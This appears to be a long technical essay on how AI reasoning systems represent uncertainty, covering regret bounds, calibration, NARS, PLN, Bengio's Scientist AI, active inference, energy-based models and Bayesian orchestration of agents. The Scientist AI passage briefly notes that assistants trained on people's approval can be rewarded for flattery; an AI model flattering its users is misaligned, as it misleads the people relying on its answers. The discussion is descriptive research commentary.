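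A system that only ever does a few things also needs to keep fewer distinctions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and the other holds it in place, and after each action a noisy sensor reads it. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, every reading of a held bit multiplies or divides the odds that the bit is 1 by four, so a Bayesian who might hold the bit indefinitely needs infinitely many possible belief states.

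Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a controller with three memory states, which never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it. No setting of the bit gets more than three readings, so the odds can take only seven values, from 1 to 64 up to 64 to 1. The controller has too few memory states to store even those. It has no task, so we can't conclude that three states would be enough to do well at anything. But the example shows that an accurate model of a system's normal operation can be much smaller than a model of everything that could happen in its environment.

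Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticize the assumption that an agent does well at every goal. Small shortfalls can add up. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each step is only about 37% as likely to complete 100 steps in a row. They consider agents that choose actions without randomness, based only on the current state and the goal. They prove that any such agent, unless it is perfect, will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. The 2025 theorem still holds because it sets a maximum goal length, but nobody can get an ever more accurate model of such an imperfect agent's world by assuming the same failure rate for longer and longer goals.

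Lu and colleagues propose checking the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, goals of up to 100 steps and a failure rate of 1%, their method guarantees an error below 0.008, compared with about 0.07 under the 2025 bound. But the method needs the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent's model than to discovering an unknown environment. They also prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour will be wrong to some extent about transitions that don't pass this check. A capable agent could have good information about the parts of the world its tasks depend on and almost none about the rest.

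### Sixteen forecasters and no model

The theorems above all assume that the world has fixed probabilities for an agent to learn. Researchers in online learning have found guarantees that don't require this assumption.

Suppose 16 forecasters each announce a probability of rain every day. A program starts by giving each forecaster a weight of 1/16, and its own forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each day, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The program and the forecasters are all scored by logarithmic loss, which is −ln p if they gave probability p to what happened. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.22 when p is 0.8.

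Let P₁ be the product of all the probabilities that the first forecaster gave to the actual weather, and so on up to P₁₆. Each day's rescaling cancels against the next day's forecast, so the corresponding product for the program is simply the average:

P = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₁₆) / 16 ≥ P_best / 16

Taking −ln of both sides gives

program's total loss ≤ best forecaster's total loss + ln 16.

In total, the program never does worse than the best of the 16 by more than ln 16, or about 2.77. Over 1,000 days, this averages less than 0.003 a day. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of weather, including one chosen by an opponent who knows exactly how the program works.

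The weights follow Bayes' rule. The starting weight of 1/16 acts as the prior probability that a forecaster is right, and the probability that the forecaster gave to the weather acts as the likelihood. But the proof doesn't require anyone to believe that prior, so the bound holds even if the program's designer is sure that all 16 forecasters are wrong or that the weather has no true probabilities. Yudkowsky could fairly count this as hidden Bayesian structure, although, as with Wald's theorem, a prior can describe a good rule exactly without being anyone's opinion.

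The resemblance to Bayes' rule is weaker with other kinds of loss. Suppose the 16 advisers recommend actions instead of giving probabilities, and each action has a loss between 0 and 1. Each round, the program can follow an adviser chosen at random with probability proportional to weight, then multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss). If it sets the number η correctly for 1,000 rounds, its expected regret is at most √(1,000 × ln 16 / 2), or about 37. The best value of η depends on the number of rounds and advisers, not on how probable anyone thinks a loss is, although e^(−η × loss) could still be called a likelihood.

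Low regret ensures good predictions only if at least one forecaster in the comparison predicts well. The machine discussed earlier tosses a fair coin, but its only two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the machine and both hypotheses each have a total loss of 83.7, so the machine has no regret relative to the better hypothesis. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have lost only 69.3. Regret bounds don't require realizability, but they offer a weaker guarantee, which is to do almost as well as the best forecaster in the comparison.

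### Calibration on any sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. In 1998, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without a model of how the sequence arises.

The forecaster must use some randomness. If its forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make them miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra let the opponent know the forecaster's method and its past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

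In one simple version, the forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 40% and 50%, and records its errors at each. Suppose it has rained on 5 more of the 40% days than forecast, and on 5 fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50% for today. If it rains, a forecast of 40% increases the error and a forecast of 50% reduces it. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. On average these changes nearly cancel, whatever the opponent does, and they cancel more closely if the forecaster uses more finely spaced numbers. There is always a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers unless one number has no error, in which case the forecaster can use that one.

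A Bayesian with a bad set of hypotheses has no such guarantee. The machine whose forecasts keep swinging between 25% and 75% conditionalizes perfectly but never becomes calibrated, because its fair coin lands heads half the time after either forecast. Foster and Vohra's forecaster would become calibrated on the same coin without any hypotheses about it.

But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts have no mutual information with the weather. Someone who noticed the pattern could alternate between 0% and 100% and be right every time.

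## What do NARS and Probabilistic Logic Networks use in place of a single probability?

A machine that has to learn new concepts, answer unexpected questions and finish on time may need to store more than a probability with each belief, even though a forecaster can score well with probabilities alone. Two long-running programmes to build general AI based their designs on this idea. The computer scientist Pei Wang has been developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, since the early 1990s. It attaches two numbers to every belief and treats neither as a probability. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues designed Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, to keep some of what makes NARS attractive while staying within probability theory.

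### Reasoning without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In the tutorial *NARS*, he explains this to mean that the system has finite computing power, has to work in real time, and must be open to tasks nobody expected. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021), he concludes that such a system can't depend on a ready-made algorithm for each type of problem, because there may be none, or it may take too long. The system must instead build answers from small, general inference steps. It is "non-axiomatic" in that new evidence can overturn any belief it has learned from experience.

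NARS writes a basic belief as S → P, meaning roughly "S is a kind of P". If w is the amount of evidence about the belief and w⁺ is the amount in its favour, its two numbers are

frequency f = w⁺ / w, and confidence c = w / (w + k).

The constant k stands for a fixed amount of future evidence. Wang usually sets it to 1, as he does in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2001). When k is 1, confidence is the amount of evidence the system has now divided by the amount it will have after one more observation.

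Suppose an engineer examines four noisy pumps and finds that three are faulty. In NARS, the belief "noisy pumps are faulty" then has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. One more pump would change the frequency to either 3/5 or 4/5, so NARS can also express the belief as the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The interval's width is always 1 minus the confidence.

A colleague examines 16 other noisy pumps and finds six faulty, which gives a frequency of 0.375 and a confidence of about 0.94. NARS combines the two engineers' beliefs by adding up their evidence. Three faulty pumps in four and six in 16 make nine in 20, so the frequency is now 0.45 and the confidence is 20/21, or about 0.95. Confidence has risen even though the engineers got very different results, because it measures the amount of evidence and not how well the evidence agrees.

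To choose between options, the system needs a single number, which Wang calls the expectation:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2

The expectation is 0.7 for the first four pumps and 1/2 when there is no evidence. If one repair has worked 19 times out of 20 and another has worked three times out of three, their expectations are 0.93 and 0.88, so NARS chooses the repair with the longer record. With k = 0.1, it would choose the one with the shorter record. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and doesn't think it has a best value.

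Evidence in NARS also includes shared properties. If faulty pumps and noisy pumps both run hot, that supports the belief that noisy pumps are faulty. If faulty pumps leak and noisy ones don't, that counts against it. A frequency of 0.75 can therefore be based on both observed pumps and shared properties, so it isn't generally the proportion of noisy pumps that are faulty.

### Passing evidence along a chain

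NARS has separate rules for reasoning from kinds to their members and from examples to kinds. In the tutorial's version, deduction takes M → P with values f₁ and c₁, and S → M with values f₂ and c₂. It concludes S → P with

f = f₁ × f₂, and c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂.

If "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" each have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, then "robins are animals" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81.

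Induction starts from two facts about the same kind of thing, M → P and M → S, and concludes S → P. The amounts of evidence for the conclusion are

w⁺ = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂, and w = f₂ × c₁ × c₂.

For example, if swans are swimmers and swans are birds, again with frequencies of 1 and confidences of 0.9, then w and w⁺ are both 0.81. NARS concludes that birds are swimmers, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.81/1.81, or 0.45. A second swimming species raises the confidence to 0.62. A third species, which can't swim, lowers the frequency to 0.67 but raises the confidence to 0.71. When k is 1, no single induction can give a confidence above 0.5, because a whole species counts as at most one piece of evidence about birds, however much evidence the system has about that species.

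Ordinary probability theory doesn't justify either step without more information. If 90% of birds fly and all penguins are birds, the proportion of penguins that fly could still be anything from 0 to 1. NARS draws a provisional conclusion anyway and relies on later evidence to correct it.

### The case against one number

Wang argues in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) that one probability per belief isn't enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs. Suppose a monitor has stored 0.75 as the probability that a noisy pump is faulty, and a second source gives 0.375. If the first figure comes from 4 pumps and the second from 16, the combined figure should be 0.45. If the first comes from 400 pumps instead, the combined figure should be about 0.74. The two probabilities are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the probabilities can't give both answers.

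*Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 1993, posted online in 2013) gives an earlier and fuller version of the argument. A Bayesian system learns by conditionalizing on a proposition, which Wang calls an explicit condition. The proposition must be either true or false, and the system must already assign it a prior probability above zero. The knowledge behind the prior, which he calls the implicit condition, has none of these restrictions. It can include statistics, an expert's guess, or examples the system cannot describe. A designer who hears about the colleague's 16 pumps before the system starts running can use them to choose the prior. If the report arrives later, the system may have no way to incorporate it.

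Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence, solves only part of this problem. If experience changes the probability of A to m, the rule gives every other proposition X the probability

m × p(X | A) + (1 − m) × p(X | not A).

If the monitor uses the colleague's 0.375 as m, its own probability becomes 0.375, no matter how many pumps the old 0.75 was based on. Wang calls this "updating" because the new opinion replaces the old one. He uses "revision" to mean combining the two.

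### What the Bayesian can store

The Bayesian can answer that the monitor should have kept a distribution over the unknown proportion of noisy pumps that are faulty. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Every faulty pump adds 1 to a, and every sound pump adds 1 to b. A monitor that starts with Beta(1/2, 1/2) will have Beta(3.5, 1.5) after the first four pumps, with a mean of 0.7. After the colleague's 16 pumps it will have Beta(9.5, 11.5), with a mean of 0.45. The monitor updates by ordinary conditionalization on facts such as "this pump is faulty", and the sum a + b records how much evidence it has received.

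The mean of 0.7 matches the NARS expectation exactly. Substituting the definitions of f and c into Wang's formula gives

e = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k),

which is the mean for a Bayesian who started with Beta(k/2, k/2). The NARS interval matches Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a credal set instead of one prior. For a yes-or-no question, the set contains every Beta(t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. After three faulty pumps in four, the means of its members are (3 + t)/5, so they run from 0.6 to 0.8.

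| Faulty pumps | NARS frequency and confidence | NARS expectation | Mean from Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Walley's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None examined | Undefined, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 6 in 16 | 0.375, 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| 9 in 20 | 0.45, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.48 |

Walley's set of priors gives the widest possible interval at first, but the interval still narrows with observations, so the set avoids the belief inertia described earlier. The interval narrows because no prior in the set has more weight than a single observation.

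In 2001 Wang noticed both the match with Walley's intervals and the similarity between his expectation and the Bayesian result. He denies that this makes NARS an application of probability theory, because NARS doesn't assume that there is a true frequency to estimate. In a changing world the observed frequency may never converge. But a Bayesian needn't believe in a true frequency either. De Finetti showed that anyone who thinks the order of an infinite series of observations is irrelevant will have the same credences as someone with a probability distribution over an unknown frequency. NARS also ignores order when it adds up evidence, so a sudden change in the pumps would cause problems for both methods.

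Some of Wang's other objections are weaker. Cheeseman had proposed using the spread of a distribution to show how much a probability might change. Wang replied that if a test gives the same result n times, the standard deviation of the results is zero for any n, although our confidence should grow with n. That is true of the results, but a Bayesian would use the standard deviation of the distribution over the unknown frequency. With a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, this standard deviation falls from 0.12 after four identical results to 0.007 after 100.

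Second-order probabilities can also combine the two engineers' judgements, although Wang claimed they can't combine conflicting judgements. If each engineer started from Beta(1/2, 1/2) and examined different pumps, multiplying their distributions and dividing by the shared prior gives Beta(9.5, 11.5). This method requires knowing that the engineers' evidence doesn't overlap, but so does the NARS method.

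Wang's best point concerns concepts that nobody foresaw. A beta distribution stores evidence about a question the system already has. In a mailing-list discussion that Clément Michaud started in 2025, Wang considers a die that unexpectedly shows a seventh face. He argues that there's no easy way to change the old probability distribution locally, so someone has to define a new one. A Bayesian could move a little probability from each of the six old faces to the seventh, but this isn't conditionalization, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to move. Wang instead gives up on a single consistent distribution and lets each belief have its own evidence.

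### What separate beliefs cost

Storing two numbers for each of 30 propositions takes 60 numbers, whereas a full probability table for the same propositions needs more than a billion entries. NARS can also add a new belief without adjusting all the others, but its beliefs may be inconsistent with one another.

Wang interprets the expectation as the price at which the system would bet on a belief when the only alternative is its negation. Those two prices add up to 1, as the sure-loss argument requires. But the expectation is also the midpoint of the NARS interval, so Moss's objection to betting by midpoints applies. With no evidence about which of three causes made a pump fail, NARS would pay $1.50 for a set of three tickets, one for each cause, that is worth $1. The loss shrinks with more evidence. After 20 failures, of which 10 were due to worn bearings, six to blocked inlets and four to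 bad wiring, the three prices add up to $1.02.

Long chains of reasoning can cause larger errors. In Davis's example of photographs of babies born in Brazil last year, 11 photographs of boys and none of girls would give NARS a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 11/12 for "these babies are boys". If NARS also has almost unlimited evidence that half of all babies are boys, applying this to Brazilian babies by deduction gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of at most 0.5, because the rule multiplies the confidence by the frequencies. Its evidence about babies in general therefore counts for no more than one photograph. Pooling that evidence with the photographs gives an expectation of about 0.92 that the next baby will be a boy.

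The deduction rule in Wang's 2001 paper avoids this. It sets the frequency to f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) and the confidence to c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂). The confidence of the deduction then approaches 1, and the expectation stays close to one half. A running copy of NARS might also find other beliefs that correct the error, since these calculations use only two of its rules. But the choice of formula plays the same role as a Bayesian's prior, and it can be just as wrong. A Bayesian who used the priests' prior for the babies would make the same kind of mistake.

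NARS tries to avoid counting evidence twice. If two warning lights on a pump share a sensor, MYCIN would count both, but NARS only adds up evidence from separate sources. When it finds an overlap, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence and sets the other aside. This prevents double counting but wastes evidence. Suppose one faulty pump appears in both engineers' reports. The correct total is eight faulty pumps in 19, or 0.42, but NARS would use the colleague's 0.375 and ignore the three pumps that appear only in the other report. Wang accepts this because a system with limited resources can't keep track of every piece of evidence. A Bayesian who had kept a record of each pump would get 0.42, but the two beta distributions alone would not be enough.

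The two approaches differ most in how they deal with limited time. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes a procedure NARS uses to manage its time, whereas a beta distribution doesn't specify how long a system should think. NARS groups its beliefs by concept and gives every concept, task and belief a priority. At each step it picks a concept at random, favouring those with higher priority, then picks a task and a belief within it and applies whatever rules fit. It raises the priority of items that prove useful and eventually deletes those that don't. If interrupted, it gives the best answer it has found so far.

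Wang's approach is closer to what an engineer needs than logical induction, which has a clear standard for a reasoner with unlimited time but no efficient way to meet it. However, Wang thinks a system working under his assumptions can't guarantee that its answers will be correct or the best possible.

### Goertzel's compromise

PLN uses many of the same forms of inference as NARS, and its simplest beliefs also have two numbers. Strength is an estimated probability, and confidence measures how reliable that estimate is. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) explains that PLN's original aim was to resemble NARS when evidence is scarce and Bayesian statistics when it's plentiful.

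PLN also gives each term a probability, which NARS doesn't. The probability of "cat" is the chance that a randomly chosen object in the current context is a cat. In an everyday context, the object is more likely to be a cat than a hydrogen atom, but in a physics context the reverse is true.

Suppose the system knows how often As are Bs and how often Bs are Cs, and wants to know how often As are Cs. Using s for strength, PLN's standard deduction formula is

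s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + [1 − s(A→B)] × [s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)] / [1 − s(B)].

The first term covers the As that are Bs. The second covers the As that aren't Bs, on the assumption that they are Cs as often as other things that aren't Bs. The formula depends on A giving no further information about C once the system knows whether something is a B. Goertzel admits that this is a crude assumption, though he thinks other probabilistic methods make similar or worse ones.

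For induction, PLN first turns one premise round with Bayes' rule and then uses deduction. Return to the swans, and suppose that 1% of the animals in some context are swans, 20% are birds and 30% are swimmers. All swans are birds and all of them swim. Bayes' rule makes 5% of the birds swans, so PLN estimates that

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.30 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.33

of birds swim. This is hardly above the 30% for animals in general, because swans are such a small proportion of birds. NARS gave "birds are swimmers" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45, for an expectation of 0.72. It has no probabilities for its terms, so it can't take the rarity of swans into account this way.

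Goertzel agrees that the systems differ greatly when the term probabilities are well known. He claims that their results are close when those probabilities are very uncertain, if one compares the product of strength and confidence. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, deduction gives a product of 0.302 in both systems, and induction gives 0.302 in PLN and 0.301 in NARS.

These figures depend heavily on Goertzel's assumptions. He uses Wang's 2001 deduction rule, and the later rule gives NARS a product of 0.127. He also sets k to 0.5, and with the usual value of 1 the induction product falls to 0.20. To get the PLN figure for induction, he replaces the ratio of two unknown term probabilities with 1. This can't be right for the swans, because if all swans are birds, the two terms are equally probable only if all birds are swans. With this substitution, PLN would infer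 that all birds swim, with a confidence of 0.81.

### Intervals that may turn out wrong

Goertzel and his colleagues developed a richer form of belief for PLN, called an indefinite probability. It consists of a lower bound L, an upper bound U, a probability b, and a number of future observations k. It means that the system gives probability b to its estimate being between L and U after k more observations.

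For example, with the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, the estimate from the first engineer's four pumps is now 0.7. The distribution also implies a probability of about 0.89 that at least seven of the next 16 noisy pumps will be faulty, which would put the estimate between 0.50 and 0.93. The indefinite probability therefore has L = 0.50, U = 0.93, b = 0.89 and k = 16. Only six of the colleague's 16 pumps were faulty, which lowers the estimate to 0.45, just below the interval.

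The bounds come from Walley's idea of using an interval to represent poor evidence. The probability b comes from the Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability. The NARS interval of 0.6 to 0.8 is a limiting case in which b and k are both 1, because it is certain to contain the frequency observed after one more pump.

To reason with indefinite probabilities, PLN assumes a distribution for each premise, often from the beta family. It draws many sets of values from these distributions, applies a formula such as the one for deduction to each set, and summarises the spread of the results. The conclusion then reflects uncertainty about the term probabilities, so PLN doesn't need Goertzel's shortcut. But the system has to assume the shape of every distribution and how the premises depend on each other, and b will be wrong if those assumptions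 are wrong. The calculation is mostly Bayesian, although an indefinite probability looks like an imprecise belief.

PLN is now part of OpenCog Hyperon, a software framework for general AI that Goertzel and his colleagues are developing. In December 2024, Goertzel said that work to formalize PLN's semantics in Hyperon, using type theory and a form of logic that tolerates contradictions, was still in progress. This suggests that the design hasn't settled, even though PLN's basic formulas are well over a decade old.

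### What the two systems have done

Researchers have implemented most of NARS in an open-source program called OpenNARS. Wang writes in his tutorial that its working examples serve as proof of concept but "only cover simple cases". He and his colleagues have also applied NARS in projects with outside organisations. His list of selected papers includes work on anomaly detection for smart cities with Cisco in 2020 and on a driver collision warning system in a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory project in 2022. An earlier study tested NARS's logic on medical diagnosis.

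These projects suggest that people can build useful software around NARS, but they are weak evidence for its treatment of uncertainty. The Cisco and NASA systems combined NARS with other techniques, including deep learning in the smart-city project, where the neural network that recognises cars may account for most of any success. Testing whether two numbers per belief help would require replacing them with beta distributions, keeping the rest of the system the same, and running both versions on the same tasks with the same time limit.

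Goertzel's comparison provides even less evidence. He works through one example each of deduction, induction and abduction (reasoning from shared properties). In the abduction example, the product is 0.084 for PLN and 0.118 for NARS. The examples use chosen numbers, so they show how close the two formulas are but not whether either gives good answers. Goertzel lists large simulations and practical comparisons in several domains as future work.

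## Where do current programmes for general AI put probability?

NARS and PLN store a measure of uncertainty with every belief. Other current programmes for general AI confine probability to one part of the system, such as the output of a neural network or the program that decides which tool to use, and some don't use it. Their designers seldom appeal to Cox's theorem or Dutch books. They usually argue that their design will make a system safer or more capable, a claim that experiments could test.

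### A posterior as the target of training

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a design called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the latest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

The central part of the design, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also produces probabilities, but for the next piece of text. A model trained on flat-Earth websites would give "flat" a high probability after the words "the Earth is".

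To avoid this, an automatic process would rewrite the training data so that only direct measurements, computed results and proofs count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as a claim attributed to its source. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the only recorded fact would be that the Society made the claim. Whether the claim is true would be a hidden variable, which the Predictor would have to evaluate by how well the claim explains the rest of the data.

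The hypotheses are causal models written as programs, with more prior weight on shorter ones. At least one of them must be correct, so the design assumes realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that programs can express every known scientific theory. Given a prior P₀ and a dataset D, the ideal answer to a question about y in context x is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

No computer can calculate this exactly, any more than it can run AIXI. Engineers would instead train a neural network Q with a loss that is zero if Q gives the same answers as P and positive otherwise.

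The Predictor can answer a question directly or use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes hidden facts relevant to the question. If the question is whether a pump will fail tomorrow, the Explainer might propose "the bearing is worn". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.3, and gives failure a probability of 0.8 if the bearing is worn and 0.1 if it isn't. The weighted average of the two cases is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.5, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training should reduce the mismatch.

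Bengio and colleagues don't expect the network ever to represent a fully consistent probability function, but they want it to avoid unjustified confidence, such as giving a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the network's answers converge on the posterior's, and achieving that convergence is the hard part.

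LawZero chose a posterior as the target mainly for safety. Companies train assistants partly on people's approval, which can reward flattery. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so training a network to match it doesn't reward pleasing people. Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Separate code determines whether to release each answer. In another of LawZero's examples, someone asks whether a procedure would produce 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer.

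This is a good argument for a target that depends only on evidence, but the target need not be a single posterior. A credal set conditionalized on the same data would create no incentive to flatter either.

The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem doesn't give a value for either. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it can't protect against hazards that aren't evident from the data.

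Much of the Scientist AI design is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting process must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they have not shown by experiment that current training methods can match a language model's range. So far, they have only argued that explicit probabilities would be useful for safety, and nobody yet knows how useful they would be.

### Active inference

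The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of the brain, and other researchers have used it to design artificial agents. Such an agent has a model p(o, s), which gives the probability of each combination of an observation o and a hidden state s. After observing o, it would need to divide by p(o) to apply Bayes' rule. That means summing over every hidden state, which usually takes too long. The agent instead adjusts an approximate belief q(s) to minimize a quantity called variational free energy:

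F = Σ q(s) × ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Since p(o, s) = p(s | o) × p(o), this is equal to

F = Σ q(s) × ln [q(s) / p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The first term is never negative and is zero only if q matches the exact posterior. The second term doesn't depend on q. The agent can therefore find the posterior by minimising F, without calculating p(o).

In the pump example, when the warning light comes on, p(o, s) is 0.08 for a faulty pump and 0.18 for a sound one. F is 1.47 if the monitor keeps its credence in a fault at 0.1, and 1.43 if it moves to 0.5. F reaches its minimum of 1.35 at a credence of 0.31, the same credence that Bayes' rule gives.

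The match is exact only if q can take any form. To save time, designers often make q treat the hidden states as independent. When Holmes's alarm sounds, such an agent can't represent that an earthquake would make a burglary less likely.

The agent chooses actions by estimating the expected free energy of each plan. In the usual version, a plan scores well if it leads to observations the agent prefers or reduces its uncertainty about hidden states, so the agent may inspect a pump before deciding whether to stop it. Its preferences are also a probability distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. Some of the agent's probabilities therefore represent goals rather than beliefs about the world.

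Supporters sometimes claim that anything that maintains a boundary with its surroundings can be described as minimizing free energy. Even if this is true, the description is only an as-if representation, like those that fit the pump switch, and it gives an engineer no reason to store q. The mathematics shows that minimizing free energy is a useful way to approximate Bayes' rule, but not that an agent must follow the rule.

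### Scores that don't add up to one

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, took the opposite approach in a 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence. His systems would learn a world model that assigns an energy E(x, y) to a situation x and a possible continuation y. Low energy means that the two are compatible. Energies can be turned into probabilities with the formula

p(y | x) = e^(−βE(x, y)) / Σ e^(−βE(x, y′)),

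where the sum covers every possible continuation y′, and β is a positive number that controls how quickly probability falls as energy rises. If the continuations vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

LeCun would rather avoid turning scores into probabilities, mainly because this requires a sum over every possible continuation. A language model can compute that sum because the next piece of text comes from a fixed list. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and video has far more. A planner that only has to find the most compatible continuation doesn't need the sum, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

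He also objects to training a model to give its data the highest possible probability. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so this training can keep raising the energy of all the others, leaving narrow low-energy canyons that are hard for a planner to search. His own design would predict an abstract summary of what happens next, so the model could ignore details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

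Energies alone aren't enough to make a decision when one mistake is worse than another. Suppose that when the light is on, a model gives "the pump is sound" an energy of 0.2 and "the pump is faulty" an energy of 1.0, so "sound" is more compatible with the light. With β = 1, the probability of a fault is 0.31, and at the earlier costs of 10 and 50 the monitor should stop the pump. With β = 2, it is 0.17, and the monitor should keep the pump running. Someone has to choose β, and the most natural way is to check how often pumps actually fail.

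LeCun makes a strong case that a general reasoner doesn't need a normalized distribution over everything it might see. His case is much weaker for a short list of outcomes with known losses, where normalizing may require summing only two terms.

### Learning what to do without beliefs

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and penalties, and it need not have a distribution over hypotheses at all. Some methods learn the value of each action. Suppose a monitor has no idea how often pumps fail, but pays 50 whenever it runs a faulty one and 10 whenever it stops one. Each time it runs a pump with the light on, it updates its estimate V of what this costs:

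new V = V + 0.01 × (cost − V)

After many pumps, V settles near 15.4, because about 31% of these pumps are faulty. V is then above 10, so the monitor learns to stop them. It finds the best rule without storing the 31% or using any hypothesis about faults.

Other methods adjust a policy directly, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. If the policy stops the pump 70% of the time, that 70% is the probability of an action, not a credence that there is a fault.

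The simpler monitor, which learned only values, adapts more slowly when circumstances change. If the cost of running a faulty pump falls to 20, a monitor that has stored the probability of a fault, 0.31, can immediately calculate that running the pump costs 6.2 on average, and leave it on. The simpler monitor has to run more pumps whose light is on before its values reflect the change. Since it now stops all such pumps, it will run them only if it sometimes tries an action that looks worse.

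Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, accept that decision-making in general doesn't require an explicit belief state, citing reinforcement learning as an example. They also describe 2020 work by Mikulik and colleagues, who trained networks with memory to adapt quickly to new tasks. The networks came to behave much like ideal Bayesian predictors, with the contents of their memory acting as an implicit belief state, although nobody had programmed in Bayes' rule. For tasks where such methods work, this refutes the claim that designers must build probabilities in.

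### A Bayesian manager for language models

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that language models don't need to be Bayesian, but they want explicit probabilities in the program that directs them, the orchestrator. Many AI products now consist of several language models and tools, and the orchestrator decides which to call next, when to ask the user a question and when to stop. Those decisions, they argue, should at least be consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

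A fully Bayesian language model would average its predictions over a probability distribution on all its parameters. Papamarkou and colleagues think this would take too much computation without a major breakthrough, and they doubt it would help much. In some experiments, networks sampled from such a distribution did worse than a single trained network, though researchers disagree about why. Uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about a task. A model may give similar probabilities to "the code works" and "the code is fine", which mean the same thing. It may also put nearly all its probability on one next word when nobody knows whether the code will run.

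Their first example is an assistant that writes a function in the programming language Python. The orchestrator can call agents that write code, find similar examples, check for security problems or run tests. Let Y be 1 if the current code passes every test and 0 if it fails at least one. The orchestrator stores a probability r(y) for each value of Y. After agent i sends a message z, it multiplies

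old r(y) × p(z | y)^α,

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here p(z | y) is the probability that agent i sends this message when the outcome is y, and α is a weight for the agent's reliability. With α = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Smaller weights weaken the evidence, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The orchestrator pays for another call only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost.

Suppose the code starts with a 0.5 probability of passing. A reviewing agent reports no problems, which it does for 90% of code that passes and 30% of code that fails. Its report triples the odds and raises the probability to 0.75. A second reviewer with the same record agrees, but it runs on the same language model and may miss the same problems. If the orchestrator gives the second report a weight of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and the probability becomes 0.84. Full weight would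 raise it to 0.90.

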